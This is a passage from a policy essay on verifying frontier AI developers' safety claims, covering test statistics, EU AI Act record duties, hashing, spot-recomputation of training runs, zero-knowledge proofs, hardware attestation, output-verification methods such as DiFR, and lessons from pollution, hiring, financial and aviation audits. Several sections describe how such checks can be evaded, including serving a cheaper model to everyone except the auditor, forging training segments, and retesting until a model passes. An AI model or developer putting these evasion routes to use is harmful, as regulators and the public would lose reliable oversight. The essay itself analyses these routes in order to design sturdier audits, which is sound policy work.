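The limit holds only if the tests are independent. If she wrote 30 requests and reworded each of them ten times, she may have learned little more than she would have from 30 tests, which would raise the limit to almost 10%. The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones she used. If all 300 were short questions in English, it doesn't cover requests in Swahili or an attacker who spends a week refining one prompt.

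A developer can also repeat a test until the model passes. Suppose the pass mark is 99% on 200 prompts and the model's true refusal rate is 98.5%. The model has about a 42% chance of passing on one attempt and a 94% chance of passing at least once in five. An auditor who sees only the successful run would find nothing wrong with it, so a reproducibility rule should cover the records of every attempt, including failed ones.

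### What developers must write down

Annex XI, one of two lists of required documents in the EU's AI Act, applies to general-purpose models. Providers must document the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the sources and selection of the data, and the computing power used. Providers of models with systemic risk must also document their evaluation methods, evaluation results, and any adversarial testing. These duties already apply, and HaystackID points out that the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them.

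Annex IV, which applies to high-risk systems such as hiring software, goes further in one respect. It requires test logs, as well as test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations and major changes. According to FEDIL, the omnibus postponed the technical documentation and automatic logging requirements for hiring software until December 2027.

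The EU will eventually require signed test logs for software that sorts job applications, while Annex XI requires the developer of a frontier model only to describe its tests and results. It doesn't specifically require the prompts, random seeds or software versions needed to rerun a test. The AI Office can request more information, but it can't obtain these details if the developer didn't record them.

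According to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a useful training record contains the identity and version of each dataset, the exact code, the software environment, the main settings and the random seed, the type of chip, the start and end times, and a checksum of the logs. The developer signs these statements digitally and ties them to one particular model file, so nobody can later attach them to another. This costs very little, and the signing tools already exist. But a signature shows only who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, so a developer can still sign a false list of datasets.

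### Hashes as commitments

The signed record identifies the model file by its hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights on the day of a safety test, an auditor can hash the released model a month later and compare the two hashes. A match means the weights are identical, and the published hash reveals nothing useful about them.

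Developers can do the same with training data, logs and test plans. They can also arrange many hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs to produce new hashes until only one remains. If a developer publishes that last hash, it can later show an auditor one document and prove that the document belonged to the original collection without revealing the rest.

Hashing is decades old and takes little computing power, but its limits depend on what the developer chooses to hash and when. A hash made after an incident can't show that the log is complete or that nobody edited it before it was hashed. A developer that wanted to hide four failed tests could hash five test plans and reveal only one, unless it had to enter every plan in a numbered public register. A mismatch can also be harmless, because saving the same model in another number format changes the hash. A matching hash doesn't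 prove that the company's servers are running that file.

Despite these gaps, a duty to register hashes of released weights and planned tests would cost little and make it much riskier to quietly change the evidence. Objections on grounds of cost or secrecy seem weak.

### Recomputing part of a training run

A hash of the training data can't show that the developer trained on that data. This matters if, for example, a company says it removed dangerous virology papers before training. An auditor could repeat the entire run, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The paper proposes checking samples instead.

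The developer keeps a training transcript, which records the data in the order of use, the code, the settings, and the checkpoints. The auditor picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the first, trains on the declared data, and compares her result with the second. The two will never match exactly because of rounding, so she divides the difference by the distance the weights moved during the segment. A small ratio supports the transcript, while a large one means the training in that segment differed from what the transcript records.

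In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first hashes the checkpoints and records the result publicly. The verifier then chooses segments using a random number that did not exist when the trainer recorded the result, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. Otherwise the trainer could work out which segments the verifier would check and forge the others.

An auditor can check a training run by recomputing randomly chosen segments. If the developer forged 2% of the segments, k checks find at least one forgery with a probability of about 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 64% for 50 checks and 95% for 150. But if the developer forged only one segment out of 1,000, 50 checks have a 5% chance of finding it and 150 have a 15% chance. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to recompute 950 segments.

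The cost of checking depends on how many segments the developer divides the run into. If training cost $100 million and had 1,000 segments, recomputing 150 of them would cost about $15 million. With 10,000 segments, 150 checks would cost $1.5 million and would be just as likely to expose a developer that had forged 2% of the segments. However, the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints, and each one can take up terabytes. *SciCheck* limits the storage by drawing the segments to check after each pass through the data, after which the trainer may delete the rest. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) saves space by recording the model's internal values only at the edges of large blocks and recomputing everything inside a block when someone checks it.

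#### Traces of the training data

Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes less compute and can be run before recomputing anything. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. Each checkpoint should therefore show the largest advantage on the segment of training data immediately before it. A checkpoint that the developer invented won't have this pattern.

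In experiments with GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, the pattern exposed transcripts that joined two different runs or contained made-up checkpoints. The new tests would add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run if the auditor sampled 1% of the data. The tests can't reveal secretly added data, because the auditor can't test a model's memory of text she doesn't know about. Recomputing the segment that contained the added data did reveal it, even when the segment had only 5% extra data.

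Another technique is meant to stop a developer from finding a false dataset that produces the real weights. Choi and colleagues derive the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character in one document would then change the entire order, so the developer couldn't gradually adjust false data until it produced the real weights.

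The method has serious known gaps. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions to the training data can escape detection, so the method can't yet catch a single copyrighted book or a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior). The auditor also needs the data, the weights and suitable hardware. And the protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the training data isn't known in advance, so the developer can't commit to it at the start. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning to build agents, and it produced much of the behavior seen in the summer's incidents.

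#### Checks during training and runs nobody declared

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) build the checking into the training run. Their software stores a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, links the entries into a signed chain, and replays randomly chosen steps. A verifier can later ask whether the run used a particular document. For a model with about 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

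This is a large improvement, though 2 billion parameters is still far below frontier size. The practical version also assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter a disguised program running on the trainer's own computers. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory that wants to prove a result honestly, but it is much less reasonable for a frontier developer, which employs some of the world's best software engineers and may have billions of dollars at stake.

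None of these transcripts would reveal a training run that the developer never declared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would collect the snapshots from a sample of chips and look for a declared run that explains each one. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this kind of logging was one to five years away. It also suggested that inspectors recompute segments of training in a data center that both sides trust, so the developer's data and weights never reach the inspectors' machines.

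### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Recomputation requires the developer to show somebody its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the developer prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the numbers used in it.

The developer first commits to the weights with a kind of hash. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and answers random mathematical challenges about them. A developer that had changed the weights or skipped a step would almost certainly get an answer wrong. Much of the work is proving that long sums are correct. Each challenge halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum with a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. Checking the proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing it is very slow.

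*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to audit small image classifiers and a film recommender. The developer proves that its weights came from training on the committed dataset. An auditor can then ask any question that a program can answer, such as whether the training images include one too similar to a copyright holder's picture, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. That copyright audit cost $108. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing a particular film cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. The most expensive audit, which required training the recommender twice to see how a change affected it, cost $8,456.

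Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this last figure with the $13 million average cost of a financial audit of a large American company. The comparison is too favorable to their method, because their recommender was trained on data from only 6,040 users and 3,706 films. They acknowledge that the method reveals the model's architecture and doesn't detect deliberately corrupted data. If a developer trains on poisoned data and commits to that same data, the proof will still be valid.

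Language models are much larger. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the resource requirements that researchers and companies have reported for them. The figures come from different machines and security settings, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | Nearly 15 minutes |
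| Generating text with Gemma 3 | 270 million | About 0.7 seconds per token |
| Generating text with Gemma 4 | 31 billion | About 0.02 seconds per token |
| One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Performance on 512 tokens that the auditor chose | 13 billion | About 2 minutes |

The Gemma 4 result, 53 tokens per second on a single chip, comes from the company Attestable. As recently as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive. That judgment is now out of date for text generation.

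For training, Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At that ratio, proving a three-month training run on the same machines would take about 250 years. The proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and it uses exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips aren't designed for. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a single step went through 2.9 terabytes of memory in total.

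*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving only that a saved model achieves a stated score on text the auditor chose, without revealing the weights or the training data. The amount of computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training took. An auditor of the 99% claim would want something close to this, but a refusal rate also depends on who grades the answers. If the grader is another model, the developer would have to prove the grader's calculations too.

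Some researchers accept weaker guarantees in return for speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all of a model's internal values and then reveals a small sample. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. The sampled proof is larger, at up to 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and its security depends on an assumption about how much internal values differ between models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to trust only mathematics, sampling for services that answer a constant stream of requests, and hardware where the parties are willing to trust a chip.

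### Is this the model that customers use?

Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner normally can't read or alter. The chip hashes the software and weights loaded there and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. Outsiders can check the signature, a process called remote attestation. An auditor could run a safety test inside the sealed area and get a signed statement of the model tested, the test conditions, and the result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes this use and notes that people would no longer have to trust the auditor's computers or staff.

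Attestation is fast enough for large models, and Nvidia's H100 chips already support it, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the sealed area. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* warns that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to undermine its statements, and AI developers or their cloud partners keep the chips in their own buildings. A statement also covers only the machine that signed it, so a developer could run the audited model on ten attested machines and something else on ten thousand others.

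An auditor can get around that problem by checking the answers that customers received. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this despite rounding differences. The developer uses a random seed that the verifier also knows, so both make the same "random" choices. The verifier runs a finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy would have picked each token. If the developer is honest, more than 98% of the tokens match and the remaining differences are small. A different model produces larger differences, which add up over the tokens.

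The most obvious reason to swap models is to save money. Quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer digits, makes a model cheaper to run but can change its behavior. *DiFR* detected aggressive quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. The method requires no extra computation from the provider, and the verifier can process a finished answer faster than the provider could generate it.

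Such differences also arise without any deception. Karvonen and colleagues mention that some companies hosting the open-weight model Kimi K2 served versions whose tool use matched the reference version only 61% to 72% of the time. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that degraded its service for weeks before anyone noticed. An audit of the original model would have been a poor guide to what customers were getting in either case.

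*DiFR* works best when the verifier has the same type of chip and software as the provider. On mixed hardware, its standard version could not reliably detect a small change in sampling temperature in one of the three models tested. The largest of the three had 30 billion parameters. The verifier also needs a copy of the weights, or access to one on the developer's servers, so only an auditor with deep access could use the method on a closed model.

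Simpler checks are easier to fool. One common method measures how probable the original model would find the provider's answers, without a shared seed. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until the average probability looked right. Another method compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal values and can expose quantization from as few as two tokens. But a provider could generate the text another way, then run it through the correct model and send the correct fingerprint.

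Which answers the auditor checks matters as much as how she checks them. If she checks only replies to her own account, a dishonest developer can send that account the audited model and give everyone else a cheaper one. She should instead pick ordinary customer conversations at random after they have taken place, which requires the developer to keep them and somebody to protect the customers' privacy.

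### What the law requires, and what a valid record can't show

The law requires only one of these tools, the ordinary records. As of early December 2026, the AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to publish hashes, hand over training transcripts for recomputation, supply zero-knowledge proofs or use hardware attestation. The European Commission could run some of these checks itself during an evaluation, because it can demand the weights and access to the servers that host them.

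A legislature could reasonably require hashes, signed logs of every test run and a deterministic mode for auditors now, because they add little overhead and work at any scale. Training proofs are too slow, and spot checks of training don't yet cover reinforcement learning, so no developer could fully comply with a law that required either for frontier models.

Even a developer that used every tool perfectly could have an unsafe model. The hypothetical company with the 40-word filter could hash the filter, sign the test log, prove the model's score, and truthfully attest that the filter was running on every server, but the filter would still be easy to get past.

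An authentic record can also contain an honest mistake, like the instruction in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that told Claude it had no internet access.

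## Whether mandatory audits change what companies do

Even when an auditor has genuine records, the report can be dishonest or the company can ignore its findings. Nobody knows yet how frontier developers and their auditors will behave, because the first compulsory audits, in Illinois, don't begin until 2028. Other industries have had mandatory checks for years, and several of those systems worked badly. The best evidence on how to fix such a system comes from a randomized trial with polluting factories in India.

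### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors need new certification every two years, can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report. A factory that files no audit risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

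Many of the auditors made up their numbers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared the auditors' readings with repeat measurements by independent engineers. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported that 7% of readings exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant.

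These measurements were part of a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator from 2009. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
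- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

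About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than in the comparison group. For a common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine, because those factories had a history of violations.

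However, the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The worst polluters made nearly all of the improvement, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed a factory's behavior only when they were likely to lead to a penalty.

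The trial is the strongest evidence available on who should choose and pay an auditor, but it can't show that changing the payer would be enough, because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this reform had its own effect, though that comparison wasn't randomized. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on each other, because factories could still look for a lenient auditor without random assignment, and an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers if nobody repeated the measurements.

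Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They caution that two years is a short time and that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The new rules didn't persuade more factories to file audits. Around 30% in each group filed none in a given year, some because they disputed that the law applied to them.

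How much of this would work for AI depends on what the auditor has to judge. A second team can rerun a refusal test or recheck the date on an approval, much as the engineers repeated a smoke measurement. An opinion that a developer's safeguards are good enough is harder to recheck, and an auditor whose pay depended on matching a second opinion would have a reason to guess what the other expert would say.

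The AI audit market will also be much smaller than the one in the trial, which involved 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. If only two firms can assess the largest AI developers, choosing between them at random achieves little. But it would still prevent a developer from dismissing an auditor for a critical report, which matters more in a small market because an auditor with two clients can lose half its income if one leaves.

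### Hiring software in New York

New York City has the closest thing to a completed experiment with mandatory AI audits. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

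The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the number, though it may be breaking other laws.

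A few months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and notices to job candidates from 391 employers. They found only 18 reports and 13 notices (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and an interview 60% can avoid the audit, but one using the same software with the weights reversed can't. Outsiders don't know the weights, so they can't tell whether a missing report is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

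Employers also had a financial reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a published report showing bias could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

The published audits were often poor. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) analyzed all 116 that its authors could find up to November 2024. Some auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few records. One of these audits relied on randomly generated scores, which will usually look fair whatever the real tool does.

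Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also rejected 100 applicants of unknown sex. If all of them were women, it selected 40 of 200 women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. That worst case is unlikely, but the figure was still 28% when they assumed that these applicants resembled the others.

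Officials didn't make up for these weaknesses. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city agency had checked 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had waited for complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. It had also failed to consult the city's technology office. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

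The law therefore had a vague scope, required no particular result and was barely enforced. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the law left auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The problem of scope is less serious for frontier AI. Computing power and revenue are much easier to establish than the weight a manager gives to a score. Only a handful of companies are large enough to qualify, so journalists and researchers can read each audit report closely and will notice if one is missing. The other two weaknesses could easily recur. Illinois sets no minimum standard for a developer's framework, and its officials will have to judge technical reports on a subject even harder than hiring software.

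### Company accounts after Sarbanes-Oxley

Financial auditing has had the problem of dependent auditors for much longer. In the McKesson & Robbins scandal of the 1930s, the president of the American drug company ran a large fraud for years without the auditor noticing. PCAOB's *Furthering Our Special Relationship* recounts the auditors' defense that the person committing the fraud had also set the scope of the audit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, concluded that the auditors would have caught him if they had inspected the company's inventory and confirmed its customers' debts.

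After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a nonprofit under the SEC's supervision that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them. Companies still hire and pay their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

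The inspections seem to have improved audits even though the same party still paid for them. Some countries barred PCAOB inspectors, so in 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies that were open to inspection with those that weren't. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in companies' internal controls and more often warned that a client might fail. Their clients also manipulated their reported profits less. Lamoreaux found no such differences before the inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspections caused the later ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (2015) describes a study of the same international program. The study found that credible accounts help companies raise money and invest more.

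Yet twenty years of inspections had not made careful auditing routine. The PCAOB's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* states that in about 40% of the audits inspectors reviewed in 2022, the auditor hadn't collected enough evidence to support its opinion, up from about 29% in 2020. Senators Warren and Whitehouse cited 46% for 2023 in a letter to the board. These figures don't mean that nearly half of all company accounts were wrong, since an auditor can be right without enough evidence, and inspectors pick many of the audits because they look risky.

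At the four largest firms, the rate then fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the last drop had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of happening at random, and doubts that the firms improved so much in a year. The SEC had recently replaced most of the board and cut its budget. Audit firms can contest the findings in a draft report before the public sees it. The year before, the board had published a study explaining a smaller improvement, but it did not explain this one. The article acknowledges that its suspicion is speculative because the process is confidential.

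This makes inspection results a poor measure of success. The deficiency rate can fall because auditors have improved or because inspectors have become less thorough, and the same would be true if an AI regulator reported fewer problems each year. But the law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection, so outsiders could notice the sudden drop.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that a nonprofit similar to the PCAOB supervise AI auditors. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's record supports this recommendation, but is also a reason to protect the new body's budget and board from sudden political changes. An AI version would be more vulnerable than the PCAOB because a few very large companies would have a strong interest in who runs it.

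### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's own employees did much of the official checking of the 737 MAX. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to qualified people at an aircraft maker, who act for the agency while the company pays them. The FAA delegates this work because it doesn't have enough engineers to review everything and the company's staff know the aircraft best. American airlines had an excellent safety record under this system.

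Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in the aircraft's development. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers did not.

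A House committee's 2020 report cites an internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing delegated checkers who responded said they had felt undue pressure. But delegation was not the only weakness in the oversight. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots would need. (A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.) The group's members were government officials independent of Boeing, but they still relied on what Boeing told them.

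Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and by forbidding companies to interfere with their work. Congress still let the FAA delegate work to these employees, presumably because nobody else could do all of it.

AI developers also do most of the safety testing of their own models, and their testers don't even have a formal duty to a regulator. Changes like the one to MCAS are far more common in AI, where a developer can loosen a filter or connect a new tool in an afternoon. Two crashes within five months revealed what the FAA had missed, but an AI regulator can't rely on accidents to expose a weakness that matters only in a rare catastrophe.

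### Holding the AI laws to the same conditions

These cases suggest four conditions for an audit to change what a company does. The auditor shouldn't depend on the company for its job or its fee. The company should have a clear standard to meet. Someone else should recheck a share of the auditor's work. And a bad result should cost the company more than fixing the problem.

Only the Gujarat trial tested any of these conditions experimentally, and it tested several changes together. Evidence from financial auditing also suggests that rechecking audits can help even when the client still pays the auditor. The conditions are therefore a reasonable checklist, but a law that misses one could still do some good.

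| Condition | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent selection and pay | The developer chooses and pays; the fee can't depend on the result | The developer chooses and pays; the largest developers must use a licensed IVO |
| Clear standard | The developer's own framework, with no minimum quality | Official minimum requirements for frameworks, but a vague test of "acceptable" risk |
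| Rechecking | None required | Officials can order another assessment |
| Consequences | Fines for skipping the audit or breaking the framework | Fines mainly for procedural failures; emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk |

#### Selection and pay

Neither text meets the first condition. They forbid some financial ties, but a developer can still replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

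A public agency could instead assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers. The developer should be able to object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor. Learning how a frontier company operates takes time, so the assignment should last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits. Setting the fee would be the hardest part, because there is no standard price for such work and a fee that is too low encourages the kind of audit Gujarat had before the trial.

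Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. These measures would help, but a waiting period does not address an auditor's fear of losing next year's contract.

#### A clear standard

Although the frameworks in Illinois are weak, two auditors would probably agree on whether a developer ran a promised test. But the developer chooses what to promise, whereas the factories in Gujarat had no say in the pollution limits.

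The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could correct this, but its test of acceptable risk is so broad that an auditor could defend almost any answer.

#### Rechecking

Illinois officials will receive only a redacted report, which will make it hard to check the auditor's work. The FRONTIER Act is much better because it lets officials order a second assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. But it doesn't require regular second assessments, and an auditor who expects one only after a disaster has little reason to worry about being checked.

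Gujarat's 20% recheck rate would also be too low. An audit team there could cover 15 factories a year with three visits to each, so rechecking a fifth of its 45 visits gave officials about nine chances to catch a false report. An IVO with two clients might file only four reports a year. If each had a 20% chance of being rechecked, there would be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that officials rechecked none of them. Raising the recheck rate to 50% would reduce this to about 6%. With roughly five developers in the top tier and two reports on each, officials would do about five rechecks a year, which a well-funded agency could manage.

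#### Consequences

In Gujarat, a factory slightly over the pollution limit had little to fear from an accurate report, and the trial barely changed the share of readings within the limit. The FRONTIER Act could have a similar gap, since a developer with mediocre safeguards but no imminent catastrophe might face little more than an embarrassing report. A deadline for fixing serious weaknesses, with a fine that grows each week, would close much of that gap.

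The embarrassment of a bad audit may matter more to a famous AI company than to a textile factory, because customers, investors and insurers will read the AI company's audit. But the Illinois law as written will probably improve developers' record-keeping more than their safeguards. A company has a good reason to keep a dated test log if it knows an auditor will ask for one, but it has no comparable reason to choose a harder test.

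### False assurance

Some critics think a weak audit is worse than none, because people who would have distrusted an unaudited company trust one that passed. Suppose half of all developers have adequate safeguards, and an audit passes 95% of those developers and 80% of the rest. A pass then raises the chance that a developer has adequate safeguards only from 50% to 54%, and anyone who takes it as proof would have been better off without the audit. If the audit passed only 20% of the inadequate developers, a pass would raise the chance to 83%.

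People have read more into New York's audits than the audits establish. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news coverage suggesting that Local Law 144 would make companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening. Another audit, based only on test data, marked every result in green. One auditor announced whether tools had "passed", including tools for which most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool.

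A bad audit misleads only people who believe it. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers before the trial that the old audits were unreliable, and officials barely looked at the reports. Those audits wasted money and left pollution unchecked, but they didn't give the regulator false confidence. The danger is greater when people can't judge the work themselves. Airline passengers couldn't when they assumed that a certified aircraft was safe, and most readers of a frontier AI audit won't be able to either.

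The best reply to the critics is that developers already assure the public that their AI systems are safe. Without an audit, a developer can still claim that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, whereas even a mediocre auditor may discover that nobody ran the test behind that figure. A published audit also gives critics something to examine, which is how researchers and the Comptroller exposed the problems in New York.

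This reply works only if the audit can produce bad news and readers can see the audit's limits. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report met both conditions. METR accepted the company's conclusion but made clear that little of the confidence in it came from the company's safeguards. A reader would probably trust those safeguards less after reading the review, whereas a one-word verdict of "compliant", even if accurate, would increase that trust.

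A law can encourage the more useful kind of report by requiring auditors to list what they couldn't examine and forbidding developers to advertise a compliance audit as proof of safety. Illinois already requires auditors to disclose their methods and the information they reviewed, and one more sentence in the law would require them to disclose what they asked for and didn't get.

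## What regulation costs innovation and market growth

An audit can improve safety and still cost society more than it saves. Critics of audit mandates predict less innovation and fewer start-ups. Economists have tested similar predictions for labor, privacy and accounting rules, but have not yet been able to do so for an AI audit law.

### A $5 million audit

Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 10% of revenue for a developer earning $50 million and 0.1% for one earning $5 billion.

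In Illinois, the smaller developer would pay nothing because the audit duty begins at $500 million in revenue, so the law would slightly favor it over its large rival. The FRONTIER Act could apply to a developer with revenue just above $50 million, but only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. At that minimum, a $5 million audit would equal 1.5% of average annual AI spending, compared with 0.15% for a developer that had spent $10 billion over the same period, the minimum for the top tier. The relative burden is higher for the smaller company, but a company that spends $333 million a year on AI can probably afford the audit.

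Thresholds also impose a cost on companies that grow past them. Suppose a developer in Illinois keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. It would need $25 million in extra revenue to pay for the audit, so its profit would be higher with revenue of $499 million than with $510 million. A company growing by 5% a year would take about a year to get through that range and might be tempted to stay below it, while one that doubles its revenue every year would get through in less than four weeks and has little reason to hold back.

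The owners could also sell the company to a large developer. The start-up would then come under the Illinois audit duty, but the buyer already employs an auditor and might pay little more to have the start-up covered too. The threshold therefore gives the start-up a small incentive to sell to an incumbent, even though it exempts the start-up while it stays independent.

A levy of 0.1% of revenue would avoid the sudden jump. It would raise $5 million from the developer earning $5 billion and $50,000 from the one earning $50 million, though somebody else would have to pay most of the small developer's audit. All of these sums depend on an invented audit price, because no frontier developer has yet bought an audit required by one of these laws.

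### French companies with 49 employees

Companies sometimes limit their growth to avoid regulation. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. Many companies stay just below that size.

For *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen matched patents to the 1994 to 2007 tax records of 182,347 French companies, most with 10 to 100 employees. The share of companies with a patent rises steadily with size, then drops just before 50 employees.

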